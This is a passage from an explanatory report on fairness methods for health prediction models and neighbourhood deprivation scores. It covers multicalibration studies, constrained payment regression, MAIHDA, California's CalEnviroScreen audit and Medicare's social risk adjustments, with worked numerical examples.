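Tang and colleagues call for models with several layers, in which personal attributes and neighbourhood conditions jointly affect each person's outcome. They also write that earlier work on causal fairness did not consider people's surroundings, which overlooks the two-level model Mhasawade and Chunara had proposed five years earlier. But that model includes only the neighbourhood's influence on the person, so the objection about loops and interference still applies.

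### Drawing the graph with the people it describes

The researchers who examined deprivation indices for the kidney failure equation drew their causal graph themselves. Foryciarz (2025) describes another study of chronic kidney disease in which participants help to draw one. The study examines how patients' ability to manage their condition is affected by social factors such as housing, transport, adverse experiences, barriers to care and direct discrimination. The team completed focus groups in October and November 2024 and scheduled workshops for January 2025, in which researchers would guide participants through building a causal loop diagram.

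A causal loop diagram also uses arrows for causes, but the arrows can form loops. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to more of the same. For example, kidney disease might make a patient too tired to work, losing the job might mean losing health insurance, and missed treatment might make the disease worse. In a balancing loop, a change triggers something that counteracts it, as when worse symptoms prompt a patient to see a doctor, who brings the symptoms under control.

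*Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) proposes using system dynamics, the study of how feedback makes complex systems change over time, to involve communities in deciding what problem a model should solve. Researchers in ecology, public health and social work had already used system dynamics with marginalised groups. The paper contrasts it with the causal graphs common in fairness research, which do not represent feedback in the same way and have no established procedure for working with a community.

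Such a diagram can help a developer choose inputs for a kidney model. Suppose participants explain that they miss appointments because the bus to the clinic stops running in the afternoon. A model that includes missed appointments but not transport might score those patients as if they neglected their health. The developer could add a measure of transport, and the clinic could offer morning appointments. Participants might also identify a problem that no deprivation index measures, such as staff treating them badly.

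Participants can also help decide which paths are unfair. Mhasawade and Chunara list people who might discuss that question but do not include patients, who are likely to know things about missed appointments that a lawyer or computer scientist does not.

Participants' accounts alone cannot establish causes. *Mapping the Dynamic Complexity of Hypertension Management in São Paulo, Brazil*, a study of high blood pressure that combined a literature review, interviews and group workshops, describes causal loop diagrams as hypotheses rather than proof. A small group may also leave out causes that its members have not experienced or noticed. For instance, few people can tell whether lead in their water has harmed their kidneys.

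A developer also cannot put a causal loop diagram straight into Mhasawade and Chunara's algorithm, which requires a graph without loops and a numerical weight for each arrow. The developer can spread the loops out over time, so that tiredness this year affects employment next year, but estimating the weights then requires records of the same patients over several years. Researchers can also turn the diagram into a computer simulation, which can represent the feedback directly but still requires data to set the strength of each effect.

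Another project that Foryciarz describes uses simulation to correct the data instead of the predictions. The team is using kidney disease records from a large primary care registry to estimate how many patients would have developed kidney failure if doctors had not used race-based criteria for diagnosis and treatment. This counterfactual is much clearer than asking what a patient would have been like with a different race, because it changes a specific medical practice. The corrected data would still include any harm that poor housing or transport has done to patients' kidneys, and a clinic needs its risk score to reflect that harm.

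## Which other fairness methods suit population data?

Several fairness methods need only recorded outcomes and each person's group memberships, without a causal diagram. They suit population data because they can handle many overlapping groups, very small groups, or people in a place where the model has never been used. All of them can treat neighbourhoods as groups, though few studies have tried this. None of them can correct labels that wrongly record who is in need.

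### Correcting many overlapping groups

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated in every group on a long list, where one person can belong to several groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea with a toy example. In it, half the members of a group are certain to have the outcome and half are certain not to. A model that predicts 50% for everyone is calibrated for the group as a whole, but its predictions don't show which members will have the outcome. If either half is added to the list, the model has to give the two halves different predictions.

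The developer starts with a finished model and some records not used to train it. For each group on the list, software compares the average prediction with the observed rate. It shifts the predictions in the group with the largest gap and checks all the groups again, repeating until no gap exceeds a chosen tolerance.

In an invented example, a model predicts a 10% risk of heart disease for each of a city's 8,000 residents. The prediction is right on average, since 800 of them develop it. The list contains four groups: older people, younger people, residents of deprived areas and residents of other areas.

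| | People | Actual risk | Original prediction | After correcting for age | After correcting for area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, deprived area | 3,000 | 16% | 10% | 15% | 16.5% |
| Older, other area | 1,000 | 12% | 10% | 15% | 13.5% |
| Younger, deprived area | 1,000 | 8% | 10% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Younger, other area | 3,000 | 4% | 10% | 5% | 3.5% |

Correcting for age makes the average prediction correct for both older and younger people, but leaves predictions 1.5 points too low in deprived areas and 1.5 points too high elsewhere. Correcting for area then raises the average prediction for older people to 15.75%, above the actual figure of 15%. The procedure stops there if the tolerance is one percentage point, but would return to age and continue if it were below 0.75 points.

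All four groups are now within the tolerance, but older people outside deprived areas have a predicted risk of 13.5% and an actual risk of 12%. The list included "older" and "other area" but not their combination. If the developer added the four combinations to the list, the procedure would correct the predictions for them too.

Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, compared correcting for race and gender separately with correcting for combinations of the two. Their models predicted which patients would be admitted to hospital from two emergency departments in Boston. At the larger department, with 160,016 visits, the average calibration error among groups defined by both race and gender was 0.083. Correcting for race and gender separately reduced it to 0.074, and correcting for the combinations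 reduced it to 0.065. At the children's hospital, the separate corrections reduced the error from 0.111 to 0.086, and correcting for the combinations reduced it to 0.080. The corrections changed the AUC by no more than 0.01.

The example above corrects only the average in each group, an approach called multiaccuracy. Full multicalibration, which Lett and colleagues used, repeats the check at each level of the score within each group. This takes much more data because it splits every group into smaller pieces. Lett and colleagues ignored any piece with less than 0.1% of the sample, or about 160 visits. American Indian and Alaska Native patients made only 427 visits, so when these were split by gender and score, at most two pieces could have been large enough to correct.

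### A million patients in Israel

Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, tested the approach on records from Clalit, which insures and provides care for over half of Israel's population. They corrected two established scores: the American heart-risk calculator that PREVENT was designed to replace, and FRAX, which predicts bone fractures. Each test involved more than a million patients.

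The groups were defined by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Both scores were reasonably accurate on average but wrong for many of the groups. For each group, the researchers measured the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate. The correction reduced the variance of this gap across groups by 98.8% for the heart score and 94.3% for the fracture score.

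Part of this large improvement is to be expected, because the algorithm reduces the same gap that the researchers measured. They held back 30% of patients for the test, but the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* notes that these patients came from the same insurer and that the smallest group had 5,000 people. The result is strong evidence for large groups in a stable population, but provides little evidence about a minority of a few hundred.

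Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, then tested whether the correction still works in a different population. They applied it to one set of patients and measured the results in others who differed in place and time or in migration background. The average error across groups fell by 71.8% and its variance by 70.7%. These gains are smaller than those in the 2021 study, though the two studies used different tests. They still suggest that a health system does not need to redo the correction whenever its population changes.

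Groups can also be defined by where people live. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes an American medical centre that checked a population-health model by race, gender and the Healthy Places Index, which scores neighbourhoods on living conditions. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses survey data on 11,079 Americans to test predictions of who will need a lot of care, and includes region and poverty among its 14 groups. A developer could also define groups by exposure, such as people who live within 200 metres of a motorway.

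### When correction adds little

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, including an American survey of medical spending. On tabular data, such as most health records, the algorithms did not improve simple neural networks' calibration for the worst-served group. The results depended heavily on the algorithms' settings. Isotonic regression, a standard method that recalibrates scores without using groups, sometimes did almost as well.

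This is consistent with the Israeli result, because Hansen and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same kind of data, whereas Barda and colleagues applied scores developed elsewhere. Multicalibration probably helps most when a health system adopts a score developed in another population, which is common. Good overall accuracy does not guarantee accuracy for every group. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) describes simulated data in which models predict well on average but are wrong for groups defined by sex and ethnicity.

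It can be hard to tell whether a model needs the correction. With dozens of small groups, some will show large gaps by chance. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) finds that measures that don't account for this mostly pick up noise. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) proves that measuring a model's multicalibration error can take more computation than training a multicalibrated model, so an auditor may have a harder task than the developer.

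The most serious weakness is that the label, hospital admission, depends on doctors' decisions. In the larger Boston department, 39% of white patients' visits and 14% of Black patients' visits ended in admission. Differences in age and illness may explain much of that gap. But if doctors were less likely to admit Black patients than equally ill white patients, even a perfectly multicalibrated model would reproduce that disparity in its predictions.

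### Paying fairly for a group's care

Multicalibration corrects a finished model, but a developer can also build fairness into training. *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending* (Zink and Rose, 2019) does this for the formulas that set payments to health plans. If a formula underpredicts a group's spending, an insurer can make its plan less attractive to that group, for instance by not covering their drugs.

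Ordinary regression chooses the weights that minimise the total squared error, where Y is a person's actual spending and Ŷ the predicted spending:

minimise Σ(Y − Ŷ)²

Constrained regression minimises the same quantity but accepts only weights that get the group's average right:

average Ŷ in the group = average Y in the group

Penalised regression allows some under-prediction, at a price:

minimise Σ(Y − Ŷ)² + λ × average (Y − Ŷ) in the group

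The developer sets λ, the penalty for each dollar of under-prediction. Suppose one formula has a squared error of 500 million and under-predicts the group by $2,000, while another has a squared error of 510 million and under-predicts by $200. If λ is 1,000, the totals are 502 million and 510.2 million, so the first formula has the lower total. If λ is 10,000, the totals are 520 million and 512 million, so the second formula has the lower total.

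Zink and Rose tested several fairness methods on data from 100,000 privately insured Americans, using age, sex and diagnoses from 2015 to predict health spending in 2016. They assessed fairness for people with a mental health or substance use disorder, who made up 13.8% of the sample and cost an average of $11,520 a year, compared with $5,880 for everyone else.

| | R² | Under-prediction for the group | Over-prediction for everyone else |
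|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 12.9% | $1,872 | $293 |
| Penalty with λ = 10,000 | 12.5% | $232 | $34 |
| Constraint | 12.4% | $46 | $4 |

The constraint removed 98% of the under-prediction and lowered R² by half a percentage point. It left $46 of under-prediction because Zink and Rose tested the formula on people whose records they had not used to fit it. The penalty was harder to control because, as written, it keeps favoring higher predictions for the group even after the group's shortfall reaches zero. When λ was 30,000, the formula overpaid for the group and R² fell to 9%.

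A formula can predict a group's average cost correctly and still make large errors for individuals. Suppose four people with mental illness cost $10,000 each, the formula predicts $8,000 for each, and only one has schizophrenia. Adding $8,000 to the weight for schizophrenia brings the average prediction to $10,000, but the formula now predicts $16,000 for one person and still $8,000 for the others. Something similar may have happened in the real data, so an insurer could still lose money on someone with mild depression. The constraint raised the weight for schizophrenia by 180%, but only 2.6% of the sample, about a fifth of the group, had a diagnosis that the formula counts as mental illness or substance use.

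The constraint can also make predictions much worse when the formula misstates how the variables are related, for instance by adding effects that actually multiply one another. In one simulation with 1,000 people per sample, R² fell from 56% to −34%, which is worse than predicting the overall average for everyone. A small penalty lowered R² only slightly in that simulation, but it also removed little of the under-prediction.

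Residents of a deprived district could be the group, but Zink and Rose did not test groups defined by place. They note that these payment systems have no data on individuals' poverty or housing. Spending is also, again, a faulty label for districts. If residents spend little because they can't reach a doctor, ordinary regression may predict more than they spend, and the constraint would then cut the payment for them. One remedy that Zink and Rose cite is to move money towards underpaid groups in the data before fitting the formula. The equivalent for a district would be to set the target at what residents would spend if they had good access to care.

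Rose has since worked with Reitsma and McGuire on *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025), which applies constrained regression to payments for private Medicare plans, using groups defined by race and ethnicity.

### How much do social groups differ?

A health agency may want to know how unequal health is across combinations of sex, race and income before it corrects any model. Two sexes, four racial groups and three income bands make 24 combinations, or strata, and some will contain very few people. Epidemiologists study such inequalities with multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA), which treats people as nested in strata, much as education researchers treat pupils as nested in schools.

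The method divides the variation in an outcome into differences between strata and differences among people in the same stratum. The share between strata is:

share = between-strata variance / (between-strata variance + within-strata variance)

Suppose the variance of blood pressure is 25 between strata and 225 within them. Differences between strata then account for 25/250, or 10%, of the total variance, so most of the variation is among people of the same sex, race and income. A programme aimed only at the strata with the highest average blood pressure would miss many people with high blood pressure. The inequality between strata can still be meaningful, because the standard deviation between them is 5 points, so two strata could easily be 10 points apart.

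The average of a tiny stratum depends heavily on chance. MAIHDA therefore pulls each stratum's estimate towards the overall average, and pulls hardest where there are fewest people. For a stratum of n people, the weight on its own data is:

weight = between-strata variance / (between-strata variance + within-strata variance / n)

If a stratum of 225 people has an average blood pressure 8 points above the overall average, the weight is 25/(25 + 1), or 0.96, and the estimate is 7.7 points above. With nine people, the weight is 25/(25 + 25), or 0.5, and the estimate is 4 points above. The smaller weight prevents false alarms, but it would also halve a real excess of 8 points in a small minority.

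Researchers then usually add sex, race and income to the model as separate effects. If the variance between strata falls from 25 to 2.5, these effects explain 90% of it, and the other 10% is specific to particular combinations. The model now pulls estimates for small strata towards the value predicted from their sex, race and income instead of towards the overall average.

In *A multilevel approach to modeling health inequalities at the intersection of multiple social identities*, Evans, Williams and colleagues (2018) applied the method to the body mass index of 32,788 American adults. They divided the sample by gender, race, income, education and age into 384 strata, with an average of about 85 people in each. Barda and colleagues' minimum of 5,000 people would have excluded almost all of these groups.

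*Intersectional inequalities in industrial air toxics exposure in the United States* (Alvarez, Calasanti and colleagues, 2022) also applies the method to neighbourhoods, grouping census tracts into strata by features such as racial composition and socioeconomic status. Average exposure to industrial air pollution was 45 times as high in the most exposed stratum as in the least exposed. Exposure was the outcome in this study, but researchers could also group people into strata by how polluted their air is.

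MAIHDA measures inequality but does not correct it. A developer could use it to audit a model by analysing the model's prediction errors instead of blood pressure. The between-strata share would then show how much of the error depends on social position, and the pull towards the average would help keep the developer from mistaking noise in small groups for real differences. The result would still depend on which characteristics define the strata. If the model's errors depend on distance to a clinic, strata based on sex, race and income may hardly show it.

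### Carrying a prediction to another population

Health agencies often need predictions for a population in which few people have been tested. Domain adaptation adjusts a machine learning model from one setting for use in another. Mhasawade, Rehman and Chunara (2020) built a version for health data in *Population-aware hierarchical Bayesian domain adaptation via multi-component invariant learning*. Their model learns some relationships that hold across settings and others that hold within population groups, such as women or men, wherever they live. When those relationships don't hold in the new setting, the model relies more on that setting's own data.

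In a simplified example, 60% of children with a fever in one city have influenza, compared with 30% of adults with a fever. Half the feverish people in that city's data are children, so 45% of the whole group have influenza. In a second city, reports come from a phone app, and only 10% of the feverish users are children. A model that ignored age would predict influenza in 45% of these feverish users. A model that applied the first city's separate rates for children and adults would predict 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 30% = 33%, without needing any test results from the second city.

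Now suppose the second city tests 20 adults with a fever and 4 of them, or 20%, have influenza. Fever may mean something different there, because people report it themselves instead of having a nurse take their temperature. A hierarchical model gives an estimate between the old and new figures. If it gives the first city's data the same weight as 20 tests, the estimate for adults is 25%. More tests in the second city would move the estimate closer to the local figure.

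Mhasawade, Rehman and Chunara tested their model on four influenza datasets collected in different ways. It improved predictions when most people in the new dataset had no test result. The researchers did not define the population groups by neighbourhood or exposure, although the model's structure would allow it. For example, a city could carry over separate asthma predictions for children who live near motorways and children who don't.

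The method fails when a relationship changes for a reason the groups do not capture. If adults in the second city mostly catch a different virus, the 30% is wrong, and with few test results, nobody may notice. The method is also designed for accuracy in the new population as a whole, so it can leave some groups with much larger errors than others.

Clalit used the group-by-group correction to solve a similar problem at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. It had no records of Covid patients, but China had published death rates by age and sex. Barda, Riesel and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*, first trained a model to predict severe respiratory infection. They adjusted the Chinese rates for Israel's mix of ages and sexes, then shifted the model's predictions until every age and sex group was within 1% of its adjusted rate.

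Clalit began using the model in mid-March 2020, just before Israel's first Covid death, and called the members at highest risk. The researchers later tested it on 4,179 patients, 143 of whom died. A threshold of 5% flagged 15% of patients, including 88% of those who died. The American government's list of risk factors flagged 40% of patients, including 98% of those who died. The model's AUC was 0.943, but age alone would have ranked patients well, since those who died averaged 80 years old and the others averaged 43.

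The Covid model shows that developers can make the correction using published rates for groups, without records of individual outcomes. Health agencies often publish such rates by district, so a developer could use them to correct a model for neighbourhoods. The Israeli team had planned to include existing illnesses but judged the Chinese data on them too poor, so they used only age and sex.

### Searching for groups that nobody listed

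Multicalibration and constrained regression protect only the groups that a developer specifies. Newer methods search the data for groups on which a model performs poorly. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) looks for them using the model's own grouping of similar cases. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) proposes local audits of "pockets" learned from outcomes.

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) presents a method called the unfairness tree. It orders patients by each characteristic in the data and compares their shares of predicted and actual events. Suppose a model predicts 100 deaths and 100 occur, but the half of patients who live nearest to a hospital account for 50 of the predicted deaths and 38 of the actual ones. The 12-point gap suggests that the model overestimates their risk and underestimates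 the risk of patients who live further away.

The software shuffles the predictions and outcomes among patients 500 times to test whether such a gap could be due to chance. It picks the characteristic with the strongest evidence of a gap, splits the patients where the gap is largest, and repeats the search within each group. Because the tree compares shares, it would not detect a model that halved everyone's predicted risk, so a developer also has to check overall calibration.

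In simulations with 1,000 patients, the tree detected a difference in 4.8% of runs where none existed, close to the intended 5%. It detected large errors in 94% of runs. When the errors were small, it identified the characteristics responsible in only 6% of runs.

Neher and Wolfson also applied the tree to six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data from 30,510 patients in an international trial of the early 1990s. The models had similar overall accuracy, with AUCs of about 0.78 to 0.82. For one model, the tree found two groups that few developers would have listed in advance. The model underestimated risk for 5,013 patients outside the United States who had no earlier cardiovascular disease and a longer "time to treatment relief", and it overestimated risk for 5,993 American patients.

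Place therefore turned up in the search only as enrolment inside or outside the United States. The tree can use characteristics that the model does not, so an auditor could include a deprivation index or air pollution, though Neher and Wolfson have not done so. They describe the errors measured in the groups as exploratory, because a search through many possible groups tends to pick those where chance has exaggerated the gap. Most of the patterns did reappear in patients held back for checking, especially in groups of at least 50.

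### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it equalises | Data needed | How it fails | Neighbourhood or exposure groups so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multicalibration | Predicted and observed risk in every listed group | Outcomes for many people in each group, or published group rates | Misses unlisted groups and fits noise in small ones | Region and poverty in a benchmark |
| Constrained or penalised regression | A group's average predicted and actual spending | Spending records that identify the group | Can be right on average but wrong for most members | None in the original test |
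| MAIHDA | Nothing; it measures differences between strata | Outcomes and social characteristics | Understates real differences in tiny strata | Census tracts, with air pollution as the outcome |
| Hierarchical transfer | Nothing directly; it adapts predictions to a new population | Outcomes from several settings and a few from the new one | Misleads when relationships change unnoticed | None in the influenza test |
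| Unfairness tree | Nothing; it finds groups with large errors | Predictions, outcomes and many characteristics | Misses small errors and exaggerates some that it finds | Only enrolment inside or outside the United States |

None of these methods checks directly whether a model ranks people from different groups in the right order, which matters when places in a programme are scarce. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, propose measuring how often, in pairs with one person from each group, the person who fell ill sooner had the higher score. If a model gets 85% of pairs right when the person from the richer area fell ill first, but only 60% when the person from the poorer area did, it will tend to rank people from the poorer area too low. A model that gives every resident the average risk for their district can be calibrated and still be unable to rank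 neighbours. Wang and colleagues exaggerate when they write that a perfectly calibrated model could rank people completely wrongly, because people with higher calibrated scores do fall ill more often.

A developer can combine these methods. For example, they could use an unfairness tree to find badly served groups in half of a city's records, then use multicalibration on the other half to correct the predictions for those groups. Keeping the halves separate matters because a gap exaggerated by chance in the first half will usually be smaller in the second, so a correction based on the first would be too large.

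## How should scores for places decide who gets help?

A neighbourhood score is a sensible basis for funding things a whole neighbourhood shares, such as cleaner air or a new clinic, but it is a much rougher way to find the individuals who most need help. Any ranking of places also depends on choices in the formula that reasonable people would make differently, and large sums of money can depend on them.

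### California's pollution score

California's CalEnviroScreen tool scores every census tract on its pollution and on how vulnerable its residents are. Tracts scoring in the top 25% count as disadvantaged communities. The state auctions permits to emit greenhouse gases, and by law at least a quarter of the proceeds available for spending must go to these communities.

Huynh, Chin and colleagues audited the tool in *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (2024). Their preprint, *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool* (2023), puts the money set aside in 2021 at about $525 million and explains how the score works.

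Version 4.0, which they tested, has 21 measures in four categories. Exposures include fine particles and traffic, and environmental effects include hazardous waste sites. The other two categories describe residents' health (asthma, heart disease and low birth weight) and their social and economic circumstances. The tool ranks all tracts on each measure and averages the ranks within each category. It then combines the first two categories into a pollution score, with environmental effects counting half as much as exposures, and the other two into a population score. The final step is a multiplication:

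score = pollution score × population score

Multiplying the two scores favours tracts where both are fairly high. In the preprint's example, a tract with a pollution score of 9.2 and a population score of 4.3 gets 39.56 and misses the list, while a tract with 6.5 and 6.1 gets 39.65 and is included. If the tool averaged the scores, the first tract would rank higher, with 6.75 against 6.3. Either method is defensible. Multiplying makes sense if pollution does more harm to people who are already ill or poor, but it can leave out a very polluted place whose residents are only moderately vulnerable.

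Ranking tracts on each measure also hides extremes. On a typical measure, tracts at the 60th and 80th percentiles are 0.6 standard deviations apart, while those at the 80th and 99th are 2.6 apart. The tool treats the two gaps as almost equal, so exceptionally dirty air adds little extra to a tract's score.

### How many tracts change status?

Huynh and colleagues rebuilt the score, varying whether they used ranks or standardised values, whether they multiplied or averaged the two main scores, and whether they included extra health measures such as kidney disease and cancer. Across all combinations, 16.1% of the 8,035 tracts (about 1,300) changed status at least once. Replacing only the ranks with standardised values changed the status of 5.3% of tracts.

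The 16.1% counts every tract that moved under any version, so it overstates what one change of formula would do. But the researchers tried only a few alternatives, and others would probably have moved more tracts. The uncertainty was also greatest near the list's cut-off, the 75th percentile. A tract there could vary by 44 percentile ranks between versions, compared with 18 for a tract at the 95th. The worst-off places are therefore fairly sure to stay on the list, but technical decisions determine whether many places near the cut-off are included.

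Some measures also count for more than the formula suggests. Education alone predicts which tracts make the list with an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.52 for pesticide use, which is barely better than guessing. Poverty, low education and poor health tend to occur together, so they reinforce one another in the total score. Pesticide use is heaviest in farming areas, which may score low on other kinds of pollution, so a farming town with a serious pesticide problem could easily miss the list.

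### What a place on the list is worth

The researchers estimated the effect on funding by comparing tracts just above the cut-off with tracts just below it. These tracts should be alike in most respects other than being listed, so a sudden jump in funding at the cut-off is probably due to the listing. They used an earlier version of the score and funding records from 2017 to 2021, and found that being listed raised a tract's funding by 104% (95% confidence interval 62% to 145%). Across 2,007 listed tracts, the increase came to $2.08 billion over four years, or about $1 million per tract.

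The doubling is better established than the total. The comparison at the cut-off applies only to tracts near it, so to estimate the total the researchers had to assume a similar effect for tracts with much higher scores. Some records listed only the political district where money went, and the researchers divided that money among tracts by their own rules. Still, several other methods gave similar estimates, and even an effect half as large would be a lot of extra money for a difference of 0.09 points.

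### Who gains and who loses

Huynh and colleagues also built an alternative score that combined all three changes. It added tracts with more people of colour living in poverty, but removed tracts with more people of colour overall. About 400 tracts would have joined the list and received an estimated $632 million more over the four years.

Adding kidney disease and cancer to the health category involves a trade-off. Pollution may contribute to both, but including them makes low birth weight, which disproportionately affects Black infants, count for less. Tracts with large Black populations then drop off the list.

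By contrast, the asthma measure understates illness among immigrants, because it counts emergency visits and so misses people who are ill but seldom go to an emergency department. Medical spending similarly understates the needs of people with poor access to care. When the researchers used survey estimates of chronic lung disease instead of the asthma measure, more tracts with at least 30% foreign-born residents were on the list.

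The first version of the tool, in 2013, included the racial make-up of each area. Later versions left it out, according to *Retooling CalEnviroScreen* (Liévanos, 2018). The choice of health measures now has some of the effect that an explicit race variable would have had.

Someone could deliberately exploit this freedom. The researchers searched through weights and methods and were able to increase the number of listed tracts in one political party's districts by up to 39%, or reduce it by up to 34%. They don't suggest that anyone has done this.

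### Putting more places on the list

The researchers mainly propose listing any tract that qualifies under at least one of several reasonable versions of the score. California had already begun to do this by accepting tracts that qualified under either the current or the previous version, which reduced the share of tracts whose status depended on the formula by 40.7%. Adding the researchers' own version would bring the reduction to 71%. They also suggest tiered funding, a lottery weighted by score, and an outside committee of experts and community leaders.

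Combining versions of the score protects places near the cut-off, but part of the improvement is automatic, because a longer list leaves fewer tracts that could be added. The longer list also spreads the money more thinly. Tiers would deal more directly with the sudden jump in funding at the cut-off. If money rose gradually with the score, a tract that lost a few percentile ranks would lose a little money instead of about half.

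California updated the tool to version 5.0 in July 2026, adding diabetes and small sources of toxic air pollution such as petrol stations. The *Preliminary 2026 Designation of Disadvantaged Communities Pursuant to Senate Bill 535* (2026), from the state's environmental protection agency (CalEPA), still combines versions. It proposes to list 2,259 tracts with scores in the top 25%, plus 9 very polluted tracts with too few residents or too little population data for a full score. It would also keep tribal lands and 436 tracts that overlap substantially with places listed under version 4.0. The 436 tracts make the list of tracts 19% longer, so if total funding stayed the same and were split equally among tracts, each would get 16% less.

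This protection seems to last for only one update. The proposal carries over places that qualified under version 4.0, but not those that version 4.0 had dropped and the state kept on the list in 2022 for continuity. CalEPA took comments until 14 August 2026 and planned to use them in its final list, according to *CalEPA Releases Preliminary 2026 Disadvantaged Communities Designation for Public Comment* (2026).

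CalEPA supports its 25% cut-off with figures such as the 15.3% of adults who did not finish high school and the 34.8% of Californians who are poor or nearly poor. But no calculation produces 25%, and those figures would fit almost any cut-off between 15% and 35%. CalEPA's better argument is the practical one that a short list leaves out places that need help, while a long list leaves each place with too little help to make a difference.

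### When richer people move in

Reyes-Velarde (2026), in *California's pollution ranking tool just dropped Bay Area neighborhoods—and their funding*, reports that six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin ranked in the top 25% in the draft of version 5.0 but not in the final version. In the few months between the two, the Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), the state agency that produces the tool, had corrected four pollution measures across California. The tracts' air had not become cleaner. Because the score is a ranking, a tract can fall when others rise, which may have happened here.

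OEHHA's *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026) describes a different problem in Bayview-Hunters Point, a San Francisco neighborhood next to a contaminated former shipyard, where one tract's score fell sharply in the draft. The tract's population had doubled since version 4.0, and OEHHA thinks richer people probably moved into newly built homes.

For example, a tract might have 2,000 residents, of whom 800 (40%) are poor. If another 2,000 people move into new flats and 100 of them are poor, the poverty rate falls to 22.5%. The tract then gets a lower vulnerability score, although it has 900 poor residents instead of 800 and they breathe the same air. If the money is meant for people harmed by pollution, the number of vulnerable residents may be a better guide than the percentage.

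Such large changes are rare. OEHHA counted 183 tracts, about 2% of the state's total, that moved by more than 30 percentile points between versions. Only 38 had been above the 75th percentile, and most of those fell because the Census Bureau had redrawn their boundaries. The online map now marks tracts with sharp changes and includes advice to look at local information as well.

Residents' complaints about Bayview-Hunters Point also led OEHHA to find two mistakes. The draft had left out some diesel emissions, and a wrong address had put a producer of hazardous waste outside the tract. Comparing different formulas would not have revealed either mistake, because every formula would have used the same faulty data. The National Academies' *Constructing Valid Geospatial Tools for Environmental Justice* (2024) recommends checking such tools both statistically and with the communities they describe.

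OEHHA says it did not design the tool for every funding decision, and that a community with serious local problems can still score low. Huynh and colleagues point out that the state spends the money on affordable housing, public transport and farming projects as well as cleaner air, and that a pollution score may not show where housing is most needed.

### How Medicare pays for deprivation

Since 1986, Medicare has paid hospitals more for treating people on low incomes, as Sheingold, Zuckerman and colleagues (2022) note in *Reflections Accompanying a Report on Addressing Social Drivers of Health*. Medicare began using scores for patients' neighbourhoods more recently, mostly with accountable care organisations (ACOs), which are groups of doctors and hospitals that can keep part of the savings if their patients cost Medicare less than a target amount.

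In 2023, a pilot called ACO REACH began adjusting these targets using the Area Deprivation Index and whether each patient also had Medicaid. It raised the target by $30 a month for each patient in the most disadvantaged tenth and lowered it by $6 a month for each patient in the better-off half. The increases and reductions each came to $300 for every 100 patients, so the adjustment moved money between ACOs without adding any. Medicare also began paying some new ACOs in advance, with larger payments for patients from more deprived neighbourhoods.

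These payments depend on an index determined mostly by house prices. An ACO that treats poor tenants in an expensive city could therefore get less than its patients' circumstances justify, although counting Medicaid patients separately makes up for some of the shortfall.

Since 2025, Medicare has cut back social adjustments, mainly in how it scores quality. Its payment rules for 2026 removed a bonus for ACOs that scored well while treating many people who were poor or lived in deprived areas, and dropped a similar bonus planned for hospitals. ACO REACH is due to end at the close of 2026, but the extra payments to hospitals with many low-income patients continue.

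Sheingold and colleagues warned in 2022 that even a temporary formula is hard to change, because providers and communities soon start investing based on the money it brings. That is a reason to test an index before attaching payments to it.

### Does adjusting for poverty excuse worse care?

The longest-running argument about adjusting for social conditions in Medicare concerns its penalties for readmissions. Since 2012, Medicare has cut payments by up to 3% to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than expected. The expected rate accounts for patients' age and illnesses but not their poverty.

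Hospitals with many poor patients consider this unfair, because someone with no transport or no help at home may return to the hospital even after good treatment. Critics of adjustment answer that it would set a lower standard for the care of poor people.

Suppose that, nationally, 20% of poor patients and 12% of other patients return. One hospital's patients are 60% poor and another's are 20% poor, so their expected rates are 16.8% and 13.6%. Their actual rates are 18% and 13.6%. Without adjustment, the first hospital looks 4.4 points worse than the second. Adjustment removes most of that gap, but the first hospital still does 1.2 points worse than expected, while the second matches its expected rate.

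The critics' objection is strongest if the national figure of 20% is partly a result of bad care. Perhaps hospitals everywhere send poor patients home without checking that they can afford their medicines, and only 15% would return if hospitals did check. The adjustment would then treat five percentage points of avoidable readmissions as normal. Researchers can't detect this from readmission data, which show how often patients came back but not how often they would have with better care.

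Sheingold and colleagues describe two policy views that lead to different uses of the same information. One is that poor patients will do worse even with identical care, so Medicare should adjust quality measures or payments to compensate. The other is that Medicare should expect equally good results for every patient but accept that these cost more to achieve for some. The second view answers much of the objection, because Medicare can pay a hospital more to arrange transport and home visits for poor patients while still publishing its unadjusted readmission rate. The extra money does not hide poor results the way an adjusted quality score can.

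As a compromise, since the 2019 fiscal year Medicare has set penalties by comparing each hospital with others that have a similar share of patients on both Medicare and Medicaid. This changes which hospitals pay a penalty but does not change the published readmission rates. Some of the risk that the critics describe remains, because a whole group of hospitals could be doing badly.

Area scores are especially unsuitable for judging a provider. Sheingold and colleagues point out that a hospital's patients are unlikely to be typical of the area around it. A specialist hospital in a poor district may treat mostly rich people from elsewhere, and adjusting for the score of its address would excuse failings unrelated to poverty. The researchers consider area scores more useful for directing extra money to communities and the practices that serve them, at least until better data on individuals are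 available.

### Places or people?

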